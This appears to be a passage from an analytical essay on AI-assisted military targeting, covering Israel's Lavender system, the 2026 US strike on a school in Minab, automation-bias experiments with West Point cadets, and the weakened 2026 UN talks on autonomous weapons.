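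The military's denial of any predictive system is difficult to believe because one of its own officers had described one. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which +972 obtained on video, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture cannot show how officers used such a system after 7 October.

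The two accounts of the reviews could both be accurate, because the military described what its directives required and the officers described what they did. The directives required an independent examination, but that does not show that anyone carried one out.

The testimony is also limited because it comes from six anonymous officers whom readers cannot question and who each saw only part of a large operation. Some important details come from one or two of them. The 20 seconds, for example, is B.'s figure for his own work. The officers also disagree about how many civilians the army would accept killing with each junior suspect. One said up to 15, another said up to 20, and B. said the number dropped to five for a time. One officer recalled that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two, but others dated the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war and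 the expansion of the tracking lists to some weeks later.

+972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the newspaper's parallel story is not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the reports without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the officers' account of the output's quality but does not show how long anyone spent checking it.

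### An order to defer

If the officers' account is right, Lavender's output was wrong about one time in ten, and officers could check it against the raw intelligence. One source said that verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. The label "automation bias" is hard to apply here because the army had told its officers to defer to the system.

The officers also expected about one name in ten to be wrong, so they were not overestimating the machine when they passed the list on. One source said that even if you were unsure about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". On this account, the army had decided to accept wrongful attacks at a known rate, and warning its officers about automation bias would have changed nothing.

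Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* argues that humans made all the decisions that mattered. Much of the testimony supports this. People set the threshold, chose to strike homes, and decided how many civilian deaths they would accept. One officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Still, something like automation bias may have helped to produce the policy. B. recalled that officers at first checked the machine's output for errors, then stopped because it was usually right. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger do distort judgement, but the alternative to the machine was an analyst with time to read the file. The army then made the officers' habit a rule, much as the US Army had trained Patriot crews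 to trust their system.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Early Iranian reports gave 165 and 168, and in April the local prosecutor reduced the official toll to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), published eleven days after the strike, gave the figure of at least 175. The lower figures deserve more weight because they come from later work that identified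 victims one by one.

Munitions experts thought that images of the fragments matched Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States was known to operate in the conflict, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door that had once included the school building. Officers at CENTCOM had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

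The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an American intelligence analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the database still listed the building as a naval facility.

The database also fed the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar, other sensor data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days,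 which averages more than 340 a day.

Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old and concern a different kind of mistake from the one at Minab. The missiles there hit the building that the record described, but the record was wrong about what the building had become.

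### Why a second look could fail

Suppose software proposes a strike on this building because its database lists a naval facility there. The officer reviewing the strike opens the target's record, which comes from the same database. The officer and the software then agree only because they share a source, and ten more reviewers with the same record would agree too. The two Patriot batteries whose matching reports preceded the F/A-18 shootdown may have had the same problem. More time helps only if the officer uses it to check other evidence, such as a recent satellite image, local websites or the analyst's note from 2019.

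An officer in that position would not be showing automation bias in the strict sense, because the contrary evidence was in a tool not connected to the official database. But evidence suggests that people higher up had reason to look further. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify such intelligence.

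If CNN's sources are right, the software correctly warned that the record was old, and people overrode the warning. Such a warning does not show that a building is a school, but it does show an officer where to check. Overriding it would be closer to the mistake of the Vincennes crew, who disregarded correct data from their own computers, than to blind trust in a machine.

### People or AI

People immediately suspected AI, partly because the school strike came days after a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Semafor reported its sources' view in the title of its article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Just Security noted that officials had said an error by an AI-assisted system was unlikely. Lawfare, an American journal of law and security, blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets.

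In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the internal review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The article comes from a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the findings by mentioning only AI, one of the four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

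David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab strike (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but that person may still have relied too much on the software, since automation bias is a failure of people who have the final decision.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a better way to divide the blame. It argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures and make them routine. A stale record does harm only when someone uses it, and software that turns records into thousands of proposed strikes uses many more of them and leaves people less time to check each one.

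The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to identify civilians near targets. A programme launched in 2022 called for mapping the civilian presence around a target before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. The programme would have supplied the kind of separate information that the target record lacked, though nobody can show that it would have saved this school.

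### An unpublished inquiry

In July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which stops short of accepting responsibility.

Outsiders have therefore had to judge the strike's legality without the official record. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law of armed conflict requires. A United Nations mission later found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum were still working through the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary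 School* (2026).

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarising Bloomberg, reported that the military had meanwhile made dozens of changes to its Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian or military use. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

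These changes address the right fault, because they bring in evidence from outside the target record. But when Maven flags an old entry in the official databases, a person still has to investigate and update it. CNN reported that officers had bypassed such warnings before Minab.

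## Meaningful human control: what it requires, whether people can supply it, and what states have agreed

A person very probably made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, and one officer who approved Lavender's targets said he spent about 20 seconds on each. Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons have argued for more than a decade that this kind of approval is not enough. They want "meaningful human control", and much of the dispute over these weapons is about what "meaningful" requires.

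### What would make control meaningful

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. The phrase spread partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it required.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define meaningful human control in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Their definition requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must also have tested it, and its operators must have the training to control it effectively. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision to fire, but they had too little information, and their training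 had taught them to trust the system.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, "tracking", requires the system, including the people and organisation around it, to respond to the moral reasons that ought to govern its use. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects. On this account, having a person approve each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

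Lavender might pass the tracing test because, if the officers are right, someone senior knew the error rate and accepted it. It would fail the tracking test, because a review that checks only whether the target is male cannot respond to the most important reason, whether he is a fighter.

The US Defense Department instead requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This standard comes from Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, and American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. "Control" suggests that somebody can intervene after a weapon is switched on, but a commander can exercise judgement just by deciding where and when to switch it on. Without further definition, either standard is open to Hawley's objection that a "warm body" at the console could satisfy it.

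President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

### Testing cadets and civilians

These definitions are useful only if people who have the time and information to check a machine do so. In 2022 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether they were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

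In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

After five practice pictures, each person judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in testing. In the five easier rounds, people could check the advice against the picture.

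In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the AI was well tested, but its testing made little difference to civilians.

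Part of the civilians' apparent bias may have been good sense. They identified only 52% of the practice pictures correctly, barely better than guessing, against 77% for the cadets, so they had good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The experiment also measured algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a machine's advice. The two groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. But these figures are probably inflated. The civilians should have had about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and the analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Since "following" the advice meant changing one's answer, a person who kept a correct first answer in those rounds would count as averse.

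Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they did not test this. The academy's selection of students could also explain it, as could the three years between the surveys, when the public became much more familiar with AI.

The survey did not reproduce much of what went wrong in the military cases. Respondents were not under fire or hearing shouted reports, no commander had told them to trust the machine, and they did not have to stay alert through uneventful hours. The cadets earned a tiny course credit for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. The survey also could not measure errors of omission.

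The advice in the survey was wrong about half the time, far more often than an army would tolerate in a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers may therefore accept a rare mistake by a usually accurate system more readily than the survey suggests.

Respondents also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Skitka's students, who did not have to, followed wrong advice far more often. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests a procedure armies could test, in which the reviewer assesses a target before seeing the software's recommendation.

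### The draft of December 2025

Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days to draft "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be legally binding.

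The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the type of target in advance. Its use had to involve "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by taking measures such as these:

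- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself, so that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
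- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Most of these measures restrict the weapon before anyone activates it. This makes sense if Hawley is right that people supervise automatic weapons unreliably, because a limit on area or duration works even when the operator's attention lapses.

A separate clause advised states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It named no method, though neighbouring clauses called for realistic testing, training and understandable displays. In *Box IV* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to the clause being only a recommendation and proposed wording that would help turn the recommendations in that part of the draft into legal obligations.

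Lavender falls outside the draft's definition because an officer approved each target. Any human approval of each target is enough to exclude such software, however short the review. Early reports described reviews lasting seconds, though Kahn and colleagues, citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, think those reports were probably wrong.

The clause on automation bias therefore covered weapons that can attack without anyone approving the target, but not software whose main safeguard is human approval. It would have been relevant to the officers supervising Patriot in automatic mode, but would not have applied to an officer working through a list from Lavender or Maven.

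The definition that the experts adopted in September 2026 covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated, and it depends on what the combination can do. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that it could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed data to an autonomous weapon. Targeting software could then fall under the definition if an army connected it to weapons that strike without a person's approval, though Lavender, as the officers described it, still would not.

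According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch confirmed before the adoption that a system's capability matters, not its purpose. On that reading, Patriot would probably count even when its operators authorise every shot, because it can also fire by itself.

### What disappeared in September

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. IANS, an Indian news agency, relayed these details from The Washington Post, which cited documents and three people familiar with the talks. The organisers had switched off the cameras and asked outside observers to leave. The Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) compared the report with a draft from June and found that many safeguards had gone. Most of them were already in the December text:

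| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Deleted |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States to refrain | Deleted |
| Number of attacks without further human action | States should limit it | Deleted |
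| System changing its own mission parameters | Only with human intervention | Deleted |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should conduct it | Deleted |
| Automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate it | Not among the deletions that IANS lists |

The last row is only weak evidence that the clause on automation bias survived, because news reports of a long negotiation do not list every change. In den Bosch told states the following week that the report contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk, but did not mention automation bias.

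According to IANS, the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The nearest equivalent in December was a less specific human assessment of legal obligations. A duty to review targets would have addressed the weakness in Lavender's approval process more directly than anything else in the talks, although it would have applied only to autonomous weapons under the definition.

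The text also lost a clause, added after December, that required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as "traceable" were unclear. Türkiye argued that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability, and Italy said that people who understand how a system reaches its results are better able to spot its biases.

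The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects caused a more basic disagreement. Israel argued that the law requires commanders to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, not to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another one already required lawful use. Austria answered that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and only restated existing duties. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had singled out this ban and the clause on predictability as putting the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

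Portugal, Pakistan and other delegations were also concerned about the new word order in "control and human judgment". They feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could mean a machine controlling itself. Pakistan had earlier defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable, and control as being able to start, stop or change the attack accordingly. An officer who must decide within seconds may have control in this sense but little chance to exercise judgement.

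### A new treaty or existing law

A week later, states debated what to do with the report, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to help reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

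The United States was less categorical and did not rule out an instrument. It praised the report's explanation of control and judgement, but wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. It proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, partly because the technology changes fast. India worried that new rules would hold back legitimate research, and Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

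The Minab strike is a good example for defenders of existing law. The duty to take feasible precautions already applied, and by most accounts the problem was that people did not check old intelligence. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered a target that a person approved. Hawley's defence of Patriot's automatic mode supports a narrower argument against requiring approval for every shot, but the December draft did not require this.

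Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies but say it is not specific enough. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it. It also argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing. Panama wanted a protocol with specific prohibitions and regulations, and regretted that the report no longer included practical guidance on how to exercise judgement and control. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. The Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General have also jointly called for a treaty.

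Human Rights Watch is concerned about accountability as well as civilian deaths. Its staff member Verity Coyle warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective human control and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the weakened report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

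The dispute over the clause on unforeseeable effects strongly supports the case for a treaty. Austria thought the clause described existing law, and Israel denied that the law contained any such rule. When governments disagree this much about what the law says, telling them to obey it does not settle what their armed forces may do. But a treaty would settle it only if they agreed on wording, and in September they resolved the disagreement by deleting the clause.

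Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the review conference in November, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

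### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it weakened over the last night. Magnus Løvold's newsletter is openly critical of the outcome, but his account is detailed:

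1. On Friday afternoon the text called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
2. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. Later the presumption disappeared.
3. At about 02:00 the text still told states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer settled whether it would bind them. Russia reportedly rejected both the verb and the reference to prohibitions.
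4. By 03:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be legally binding. Any one state can therefore block the instrument's content and, later, its adoption as a binding protocol.

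Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty must now pursue it elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines, which they agreed to ban in a separate treaty in 1997 after talks within the Convention had produced only weaker limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. South Africa, which supports a binding mandate on autonomous weapons, warned in September against moving the talks because the Convention brings together states with different security interests and military technology. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.
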